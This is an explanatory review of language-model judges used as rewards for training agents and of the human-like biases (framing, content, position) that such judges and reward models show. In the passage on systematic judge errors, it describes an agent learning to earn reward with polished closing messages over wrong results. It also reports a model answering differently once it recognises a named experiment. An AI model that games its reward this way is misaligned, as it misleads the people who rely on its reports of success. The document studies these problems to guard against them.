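# Human-like cognitive biases in language-model judges and the agents trained on their scores

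## How does a language model's judgment become an agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, receives a number for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned higher numbers. A short program can supply this number for chess or arithmetic. Often no program can do so for open-ended work such as planning a trip or shopping on a website, so developers now commonly use a language model, which reads a record of the attempt and judges it.

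Language models also show some of the biases that psychologists have found in people. A model may change its answer when the same facts are worded differently, shift its estimate towards a number it has just read, prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a higher expected value, or judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. If these biases also affect how it judges other systems' behaviour, training those systems on its verdicts could pass the biases on to them. How far that happens depends partly on how the verdicts are converted into rewards, because the calculation cancels some errors completely and leaves others unchanged.

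### The running example

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) discusses the task of putting the cheapest opaque phone case on a shopping site into the cart. The system that does the shopping is an *agent*, meaning that it acts in an environment over several steps to complete a task. It looks at a page, clicks or types, looks at the resulting page, and continues until it announces that it has finished. The *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of everything the agent saw and did in one attempt. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and training changes this rule. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to maximize on average.

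A programmer could write a script that checks the cart and awards a 1 or a 0, but even for a phone case the rules are hard to write. The programmer has to decide how opaque the case must be, and whether an agent that never sorted by price deserves credit for landing on the cheapest case by luck. Andrade and colleagues point out that people often recognise a good result when they see one but have trouble turning that recognition into rules. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that the check can itself do damage in a live system, since nobody should place a real order or issue a real refund just to grade an agent. These problems are the reason for using a *judge*, a language model, with or without vision, that evaluates a trajectory or an answer.

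*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an early example of using a language model's judgment as a reward. The researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt describing the task, the user's objective and what the agent had just done, and asked whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program converted the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. In one test, they used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. They trained agents to reject offers below a user's threshold, such as 30% or 60% of the money. GPT-3 needed only one example with a short explanation to label the agents' choices accurately. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67%, and the accuracy of the trained agents fell by 28.8%.

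### A yes, a number or a comparison

The simplest judge is a *success detector*, which answers yes or no to whether the agent completed the task. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) uses one to train a web agent on live websites. The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the instruction, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions. The agent earns a positive reward only if the judge marks the attempt a success and the agent followed the required output format. One training run takes about 43,200 calls to the judge and costs about $545. The paper also tabulates earlier pipelines for web agents. Of the ten that use a reward, including OpenWebRL itself, six get it from a judge.

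Success detectors take different inputs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), the judge receives the instruction and only the final screenshot. *RoboJev* (2026), a detector for robots, takes ten evenly spaced video frames and computes its output from the model's probabilities for the words "true" and "false". An output of 0.6 is an estimated chance of success and does not mean that the robot completed 60% of the task. *OSReward* (2026) found that the main fault across a wide range of judges for computer-using agents was accepting incomplete tasks. This is a case of what Andrade and colleagues call *agreement bias*, the tendency to accept flawed agent behaviour as successful.

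A score on a scale can show how close an agent came to completing its task, which a yes or no hides. For example, an agent that picked the second-cheapest opaque case did better than one that never found the phone section. *AdaRubric* (2026) scores each step of a trajectory from 1 to 5 on several dimensions suited to the task. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) scores tool-using agents on a list of criteria and adds up the weighted scores, with the most weight on whether the agent fulfilled the task. Quinn and colleagues ask the judge for both a pass verdict and a score between 0 and 1 on shopping and customer-service trajectories.

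In practice, judges use the scale badly, bunching their scores in a few places. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs its scores should have separated were tied. When the same judge ranked the descriptions instead, ties fell to 2.7%. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores bunch between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1 as an agent improves.

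That is one motive for the remaining format, in which the judge sees two trajectories and picks the better one. A preference is not yet a number. The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trajectory a score r and ties the scores to the chance of winning a comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. If a judge prefers A in three comparisons out of four, the implied gap is about 1.1. A *reward model* is a model trained on many such comparisons to output one number for how good a response or trajectory is. Training adjusts its scores to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible, and the model can then score trajectories that the judge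 never saw. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. This is why *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports differences in reward for each configuration.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used this method to train an agent for the dungeon game NetHack from a language model's preferences between pairs of game messages. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared it with asking the model directly for a numeric reward, in web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and robot control. Rewards from preferences worked in all four domains. Rewards requested directly worked almost as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack.

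By 2026, researchers were using comparisons to train many kinds of agents. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses a judge to choose which of two images is nearer the goal in control tasks and games, and Zhang and colleagues compare whole trajectories in travel planning and research. For coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares only attempts that got the same result from the automatic check, so the judge can rank attempts that share a result but cannot overrule the check. Some systems do without a permanent reward model. During training, *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each attempt with three others and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results.

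*Separate scoring* puts each item in its own prompt, while *joint scoring* puts several items in one prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward model mixes the two, because it learns from joint comparisons but then scores each trajectory alone. *Robometer* (2026), which trains a robot reward model on all three formats, found that the Bradley–Terry version ranked trajectories less accurately than joint scoring. Its rankings scored 0.325 for agreement with the true order, against 0.655 when the model saw both videos together. In long-form writing, *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports an overall quality score of 38.98 after training on separate scores and 46.25 after training on pairwise comparisons. Joint scoring does better fairly consistently, but the size of its advantage deserves some caution because most of these figures come from papers that propose a comparison method.

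### How training uses the scores

Many current systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the loop. The agent makes several attempts at one task, the judge scores each, and training computes for each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes actions more likely if their attempt had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. Suppose four attempts at the phone case earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If two attempts succeed and two fail, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

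Yang and colleagues apply the same advantage to every turn of a trajectory, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the click that found the case. If all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group, so their system discards it.

### What counts as bias, and which errors matter

*Bias* here means a judge's systematic departure from a stated standard. For shopping tasks, Quinn and colleagues use the environment's own score for how well the purchase matches the request as the standard. A *false positive* is a trajectory that fails by that standard but that the judge marks as a success.

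The standards used to assess judges can also be faulty. Andrade and colleagues had to repair the checking scripts of a well-known web benchmark before they could rely on them, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* attributes much of its judges' apparent inaccuracy to hand-written rewards that contain details missing from the stated goal. Whether a judge's attitude to risk counts as an error depends almost entirely on the standard chosen. A judge that marks down a gamble departs from a standard of average payoff but may agree perfectly with a cautious customer.

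A language-model judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but showed severe position bias, meaning their verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

Three kinds of error have very different effects when training compares attempts. Suppose four attempts at the phone-case task, A to D, deserve 8, 6, 4 and 2 points out of 10. C and D chose the wrong case but end with a polished message saying that all went well, while A and B end without comment.

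| Judge's error | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 6, 4, 2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Constant shift of +2 | 10, 8, 6, 4 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Random error, one occasion | 7, 7, 5, 1 | +0.82, +0.82, 0, −1.63 |
| Random error, opposite occasion | 9, 5, 3, 3 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| +3 for a polished closing message | 8, 6, 7, 5 | +1.34, −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 |

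A constant shift in the judge's scores cancels out, because the group mean rises by the same amount. The shift can differ between tasks, as long as it is the same for all attempts at one task. It doesn't affect Bradley–Terry scores either. However, a shift of +4 would push A past the top of the scale, where it would tie with B. A shift also matters in pipelines that don't compare attempts but train the agent to imitate every attempt the judge passes, because a generous judge passes more failed attempts.

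The subtraction doesn't remove random error. On one occasion the error hides the difference between A and B, and on another it hides the difference between C and D. Averaged over the two occasions in the table, the advantages are +1.22, +0.41, −0.41 and −1.22. They are in the right order but about nine tenths of the right size. For yes-or-no rewards, Rad and colleagues derive exactly how much a judge's errors shrink the advantages. If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 30% of successes, good attempts earn 0.7 on average and bad ones 0.2. The gap is 0.5, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. If half the attempts are good, the gap in advantage shrinks from 2 to about 1. Learning is slower but continues in the same direction as long as the gap is above zero, stops if it is zero, and reverses if it is negative.

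Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though under a fixed training budget they also lower final accuracy. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often a judge's random error flips an advantage from positive to negative, and the risk is greatest for attempts near the group average. Zhang and colleagues add that when all attempts are about equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation amplifies the noise. More attempts can compensate for this noise. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows for a basic training method that random reward error averaging zero leaves the expected update unchanged, and analyzes how to split a fixed budget between more precise scores and more attempts.

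The last row of the table is the dangerous one because training discourages B's choice of an acceptable case and encourages C's choice of the wrong one. Repeating the judgment doesn't help because the same error recurs. As polished messages earn more reward, the agent also writes more of them, which makes the error more common. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if, given the correct reward, it is independent of the task and the output, and as systematic if it depends on them. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their frequency at the start of training is a poor guide to their later effect. In one of the paper's controlled experiments, performance collapsed even though false positives were rare at first.

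This sorting applies to human-like biases. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. If the framing is in the task description, every attempt shares it, and much of its effect should cancel unless the wording changes how the judge weighs one kind of attempt against another, as describing outcomes as losses might do for gambles. Framing in the agent's own closing message differs between attempts, so the agent can learn to produce it. If a judge penalizes harmful action more than equally harmful inaction, the extra penalty applies only to attempts that act, so it would fully affect training. Position bias depends on where an attempt appears in the prompt, and shuffling the order, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* does, turns it into something close to random error.

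### Answering, scoring and training

Researchers can test for these biases at three levels. They can ask a language model questions, such as whether it would take a sure gain or a gamble. They can have it score trajectories or answers and look for the same pattern in the scores. Or they can train agents on those scores and observe what the agents do. Finding a bias at one level is a reason to look for it at the next, but doesn't show that it is there.

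Errors can enter when a model turns its judgment into scores and when an agent is trained on those scores. Andrade and colleagues found that models describe sensibly what a good attempt at a task would look like, but then approve attempts that fall short of it. The match between scores and trained agents varies. In the one-step Ultimatum Game of Kwon and colleagues, the agents' accuracy mirrored the accuracy of the labels. Yang and colleagues trained web agents with different judges. One judge, a small model they had taught to imitate GPT-4.1, agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 held-out trajectories and produced an agent about as good as the one trained with GPT-4.1 (68.3% average success against 68.4%). When the judge was an off-the-shelf model of similar size, the agent collected higher rewards during training but completed substantially fewer tasks when tested.

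## Which human judgment patterns do language models show, and why?

Psychologists often test for a bias by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a choice or the topic of an argument, and checking whether people's answers change. The same tests work on language models because they need only a written question and a reply. Two patterns are especially relevant to judges, the framing effect and the *content effect*, which is the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. They matter because agents choose how to describe their work and can reach plausible conclusions by faulty steps.

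### The human experiments

Tversky and Kahneman (1980), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these students, 76% chose the sure option. A second group read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of deaths instead. Under the sure option, 400 people would die, and only 13% chose it. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as losing 400, so the gap of 63 percentage points comes from the wording. Doctors and university faculty showed the same reversal.

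Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life or dollar counts for less than the one before. Suppose the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives involved. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

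The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so neither choice is clearly wrong, but another of their experiments shows that people can also choose a combination that is clearly worse. Students faced two choices at once: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73% picked, combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When the researchers showed the combined sums to another group, everyone chose the better one. The version published in *Science*, *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), compares frames to viewpoints, so a choice that depends on the frame is like a mountain that seems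 taller than its neighbour only from one side.

Tests of the content effect have a correct answer. For example, the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" leaves the logic unchanged, but people are then much less likely to call the argument valid. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

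In the Wason card task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule to test is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule, so the cards to turn over are the D and the 7. Most people choose the D and the 3, the two symbols in the rule, an error that psychologists call *matching bias*. Even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such abstract problems right. Far more people succeed when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

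### Early tests on language models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems. It solved six and made common human errors on the other six. On a separate set of gambles, it showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described, including a framing effect.

Small changes to the tasks weakened the resemblance to human judgment. GPT-3 solved a version of the card task when the cards came in the order A, K, 4, 7, but chose the wrong pair when the order was 4, 7, A, K. The order doesn't affect the logic, so GPT-3 may well have been recalling a famous puzzle. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, found that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard all switched programmes when the wording of the disease problem changed from lives saved to deaths. An updated version of Bard answered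 consistently when they retested it some months later.

To address the recall problem, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new arguments and rules and gave them to both people and models. On simple inferences about which of two things is bigger, content had no detectable effect on either group's accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The main error was the one Evans had found, accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. Some models still followed the logic fairly well, while others, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, relied mostly on the content. In the card task, most models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant.

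### Models of 2025 and 2026

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested models on the disease problem and three others with the same structure, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model answered 120 times under each wording, replying with a single letter. All six chose the sure option less often under the loss wording. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1, the judge that Yang and colleagues used to train their web agent, chose the sure option in 100% of runs under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording, a gap of 62 points, compared with 50 among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

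The researchers then let the models read up to four short cards with details about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, while GPT-4o-mini's was 66 points with four cards and 60 with none. The cards mostly gave reasons against the gamble, so these results don't show that information weakens framing in most models. Those reasons alone could have led models to choose the sure option more often under loss wording, and under gain wording they already chose it almost every time.

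Models that reason at length before answering seem to behave quite differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on choices between gambles, and the models fell into two clusters. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the higher average payoff and were insensitive to whether the choice was worded as a gain or a loss. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly sensitive to that wording, more so than people. Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's thinking step and asked every model to answer directly, so the large gaps they found describe models in conversational use. A judge prompted to give only a verdict is used in a similar way.

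Framing also matters outside gambles. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose one of the options in 4.3% of responses when the description stressed individual risk, and in 68.8% when a logically equivalent description stressed cooperation. The effect looks milder for high-stakes advice. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that restating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in about a third of cases, mostly to or from an uncertain answer. Average accuracy can hide the problem. In *FramingQA* (2026), which covers law, medicine, finance and instructions to robots, open models with moderate accuracy almost never answered a question correctly under every framing.

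Content effects have also persisted. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a new set of card tasks and found that models, like people, reason better about rules of what one may or must do than about plain descriptions. Their errors resembled matching bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found the effect across several rules of propositional logic, well beyond syllogisms. The problem is familiar enough that a 2026 research competition on syllogisms built it into the scoring. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula, in which CE is the measured content effect:

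score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, while a CE of 1 divides the accuracy by about 1.7.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four families of bias in three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. On judgment problems, which include anchoring, a biasing cue moved answers by 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The order of presentation had a much larger effect. Between 30% and 66% of the models' choices between two items depended on which came first, and in opinion surveys the models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. For these three models, sensitivity to position may therefore be a bigger problem than the textbook judgment biases.

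### Have the models just memorised the experiments?

The disease problem appears in many textbooks, usually with the human result. A model could therefore reproduce that result from memory without being sensitive to wording in general. Memorisation can also hide a bias, if the model reproduces the accepted answer to a well-known trick question.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this directly on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompts either named the psychology experiment or presented it as a routine task, and they used either the textbook scenario or an invented one with the same structure. The table gives the framing effect as the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording.

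| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease problem | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented scenario | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Without the name, the model nearly always took the sure option, regardless of the wording. When the name was included, its choices shifted with the wording as people's typically do, and the shift was larger on the invented scenario. Recall of the published percentages can't explain the effect on that scenario, since they belong to the disease problem. But the model may have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to switch, and done the same when told which experiment it was in. Bose used one model and a single pair of scenarios, so the larger effect on invented content is only suggestive.

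This is a serious objection to any test that a model can recognize as a test, but it doesn't invalidate the other results. Chandramouli and Gernand found large gaps across a set of problems that included storms and wildfires, and Ge and colleagues altered the classic gambles to make recall less likely. The disagreement with Bose may be due to the model, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B to reason before it answers, and reasoning models were also the ones that ignored framing in Ge and colleagues' comparison.

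### How human are these biases?

"Human-like" can mean that models err in the same direction as people, to a similar degree, or on the same problems. The evidence is best for direction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in 200 invented management scenarios. On a scale from −1 to 1, the framing effect averaged 0.41, which corresponds roughly to rating something 7 out of 7 under one wording and 4 under the other. Most biases ran in the same direction as in people. Two were strongly reversed on average: status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen. In both cases the models preferred change, so a model used as a judge may not share the human preference for inaction.

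The sizes of the effects match those in people much less well. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, and those who read at most one card showed a gap of 19 points, smaller than that of any of the six models without cards. The comparison is loose because the students always saw the gain problems first and never saw the same problem in both wordings. Other biases are missing. People are about 35 points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already spent money on it, but Bose found essentially no such effect in gpt-oss-120B. One line of the prompt can also reverse a model's bias. When Bose named the experiment and described the model as sceptical and independent-minded, the framing effect on the disease problem went from 0.62 to −0.32, meaning the model gambled more when the outcomes were described as gains.

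Whether models struggle with the same problems as people seems to depend on the task. In Lampinen and colleagues' syllogisms, the arguments that people found hard tended to be hard for models too, even after allowing for believability. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday causal problems so that the correct answer changed, and people and models failed in similar ways. On most types of problem, one small model's answers agreed with those of individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The match was weaker for risky choices in Ge and colleagues' experiment, where the highest correlation between people and any of the leading models was only 0.42. It is therefore sensible to test a model judge for human biases, but human data can't replace measurements on the model itself.

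### Where the biases come from

A language model learns in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on example requests paired with good replies. Many models also undergo reinforcement learning that rewards the replies people prefer.

Researchers first suspected that the later stages of training cause these biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after tuning. One measure was how much more often a model rejects an invalid argument when its conclusion is unbelievable than when the argument is about made-up objects. The difference was 0.04 for the original GPT-3, 0.55 for a successor with instruction tuning, and 0.65 for one that had also learned from human feedback. For Mistral, it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 with instruction tuning alone.

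Part of this rise may come from models becoming able to do the task at all. The GPT-3 successors were also more accurate at logic, and in another of the tests the original GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, regardless of its content. A model whose answers barely depend on the question has little room to show such a bias. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in content effects between instruction-tuned models and other models.

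Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate the stages. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 and Flan, and tuned each model on each set. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, because chance alone moves bias scores somewhat. Then they measured 32 biases, mostly with Malberg and colleagues' scenarios, and listed each tuned model's scores as a *bias vector*:

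v = (score on bias 1, score on bias 2, …, score on bias 32)

Models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. If instruction data creates the biases, models tuned on the same data should have vectors close together, and if pretraining creates them, models with the same pretrained base should.

The vectors grouped by pretrained base. Models that shared a base were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, a difference of about 11%. Models that shared instruction data were 1.24 apart, and models with different instruction data were 1.28 apart, a difference of under 4%. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but the 11% difference is small, and much of the variation between models had some other source.

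The content effect results help reconcile this with the earlier findings. Before tuning, the believability of a conclusion had little effect on whether either model accepted a valid argument (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After tuning on their usual data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the data, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models still scored positive. Tuning seems to have brought out a tendency that pretraining had already set. The experiment can't show what in pretraining set it, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text.

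Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways that training text could produce these patterns. Models may copy faulty inferences that people wrote down. Or, because most of what people write is believable, models may learn to rely on plausibility, which helps them predict the next word much as it helps people in familiar situations. Studies of models' internal workings fit either account. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn a content-independent mechanism for syllogisms, but that it is entangled with their knowledge of the world. Huang and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity, with 97.8% accuracy, whether a prompt had encouraged or discouraged a biased shortcut, though that could partly reflect the wording of the prompts. They found better evidence by altering the activity along the directions they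 had identified, which cut biased answers by 26% to 32%.

The 2025 experiment covered only instruction tuning, and training in mathematical reasoning may change a model's biases more. Ge and colleagues compared open models with their reasoning variants. Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the other conversational models, while its mathematical variant fell in the cluster that ignored framing. Content effects may be harder to change. GPT-4's training included mathematical problems, yet it scored 0.41 on Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues' test with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 0.47 for the strongest of the GPT-3 successors.

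## Do framing and content effects survive when a model is scoring?

In the experiments described so far, models answered questions rather than judging responses. A judge's prompt usually lists criteria and may include an instruction to ignore features such as length. The judge may have to reply with one number or word, without reasoning first. A reward model has also had further training on comparisons, which could weaken an old bias or add a new one.

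*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with *typed decision models*, which give a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers also tested as an ordinary judge. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse of two answers, Qwen changed 6 more verdicts in 100 than when it received the same prompt twice. Perplexity Decider changed 26 more and Clef 27 more. The difference could come from the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation. Whatever the cause, the size of a bias in one kind of judge is a poor guide to its size in another, even when both come from the same model.

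Framing and content effects therefore need testing in the scores themselves. Most available tests use short text, with reward models scoring single words and other judges comparing pairs of short answers. Only tests of judges that can use tools include the trajectories of real agents.

### Reward models and one-word answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten leading open reward models score every possible one-word reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reply was a single *token*, one of the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Reward models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, so the researchers could test them all. They repeated the exercise with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

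To see how emotional tone affected the scores, the researchers used a published list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). They fitted separate lines relating score to rating for the positive and negative words. With "greatest" and "best", the line was usually steeper for positive words, so the models distinguished more sharply between good and excellent than between bad and terrible. With "worst", the line was on average steeper for negative words. Similarly, people give more weight to drawbacks when asked which of two holidays to cancel than when asked which to take.

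The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which they compare to people's preference for familiar things. Part of the effect arises because positive words are more common in English. Controlling for emotional tone removed the effect in most models for "best" but not for "worst".

| Number of reward models, out of ten, that showed the effect | "greatest" | "best" | "worst" |
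|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper line for words whose tone fits the question | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Higher scores for common words | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Higher scores for common words, allowing for tone | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The paper calls the reversal between "best" and "worst" a framing effect, but it is weaker evidence of one than the disease problem, where both wordings describe the same outcomes. "Best" and "worst" are different questions. A scorer with no framing bias could produce the same reversal by giving all unsuitable words about the same low score and spreading out the suitable ones. Also, only half of the models showed the effect under "worst". The scores do show that these models' answers to "worst" are not simply their answers to "best" reversed, since many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both.

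The lack of detail at the bottom of the scale could matter in training even if it isn't a framing effect. Suppose three attempts at a task deserve 10, 4 and 0 points, where the second failed harmlessly and the third failed and did damage. Their advantages should be +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. If the reward model scores them 10, 1 and 0 instead, the advantages become +1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. The damaging attempt is then only 0.22 below the harmless failure, compared with 0.97 before, so training does much less to teach the agent to avoid damage as well as failure.

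Reward models also seem to agree less with people about the things people rank lowest. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million comparisons from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The correlation between the models' rankings and the visitors' was 0.19 for the 100 things people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. The researchers suggest that preference collection may contribute to the problem, because raters are usually asked which response is better and never which is worse. They didn't formally test framing on longer responses or measure how reward models score failed trajectories, but their results are a reason to check the latter.

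### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models also differed widely in the same experiment. One built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while one the same developer built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated where such differences come from. They used a psychological word list that separates *agency*, which covers individual achievement (success, skills), from *communion*, which covers relationships (love, friends). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for negative questions, such as what the worst thing is. The gap was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

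The language models underneath had the same leanings, both after instruction tuning and in their original pretrained form. To compare two language models directly, the researchers treated the difference between them as a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable the more reward it earns, so one can work backwards and calculate which rewards would turn one model into the other. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the word's score is

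score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor is the average of the two probabilities, which keeps words that both models are very unlikely to produce from dominating the ranking. The second is positive for words that are more probable under Llama. For example, a word with a probability of 5% under Gemma and 30% under Llama scores 0.175 × 1.79, or about 0.31. When the researchers compared two small models from these families, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens, at 0.50. "Love" was second from the bottom at −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models.

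Training on human preferences reduced this difference but often didn't remove it. The researchers trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma with the same settings and the same comparisons, about 77,000 in total. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a different dataset, it took around 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and models built on Qwen still differed from the others after that many. A pair that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, possibly because their method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

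Neither leaning is an error, since no standard makes freedom a better answer than love. But developers who train on identical preferences can reward different things if they start from different models. Itzhak and colleagues similarly found that a tuned model's biases depend more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. These results make it plausible that a base model's framing or content effects also persist in a reward model, although one-word answers can't show whether they do.

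### Correct answers with broken reasoning

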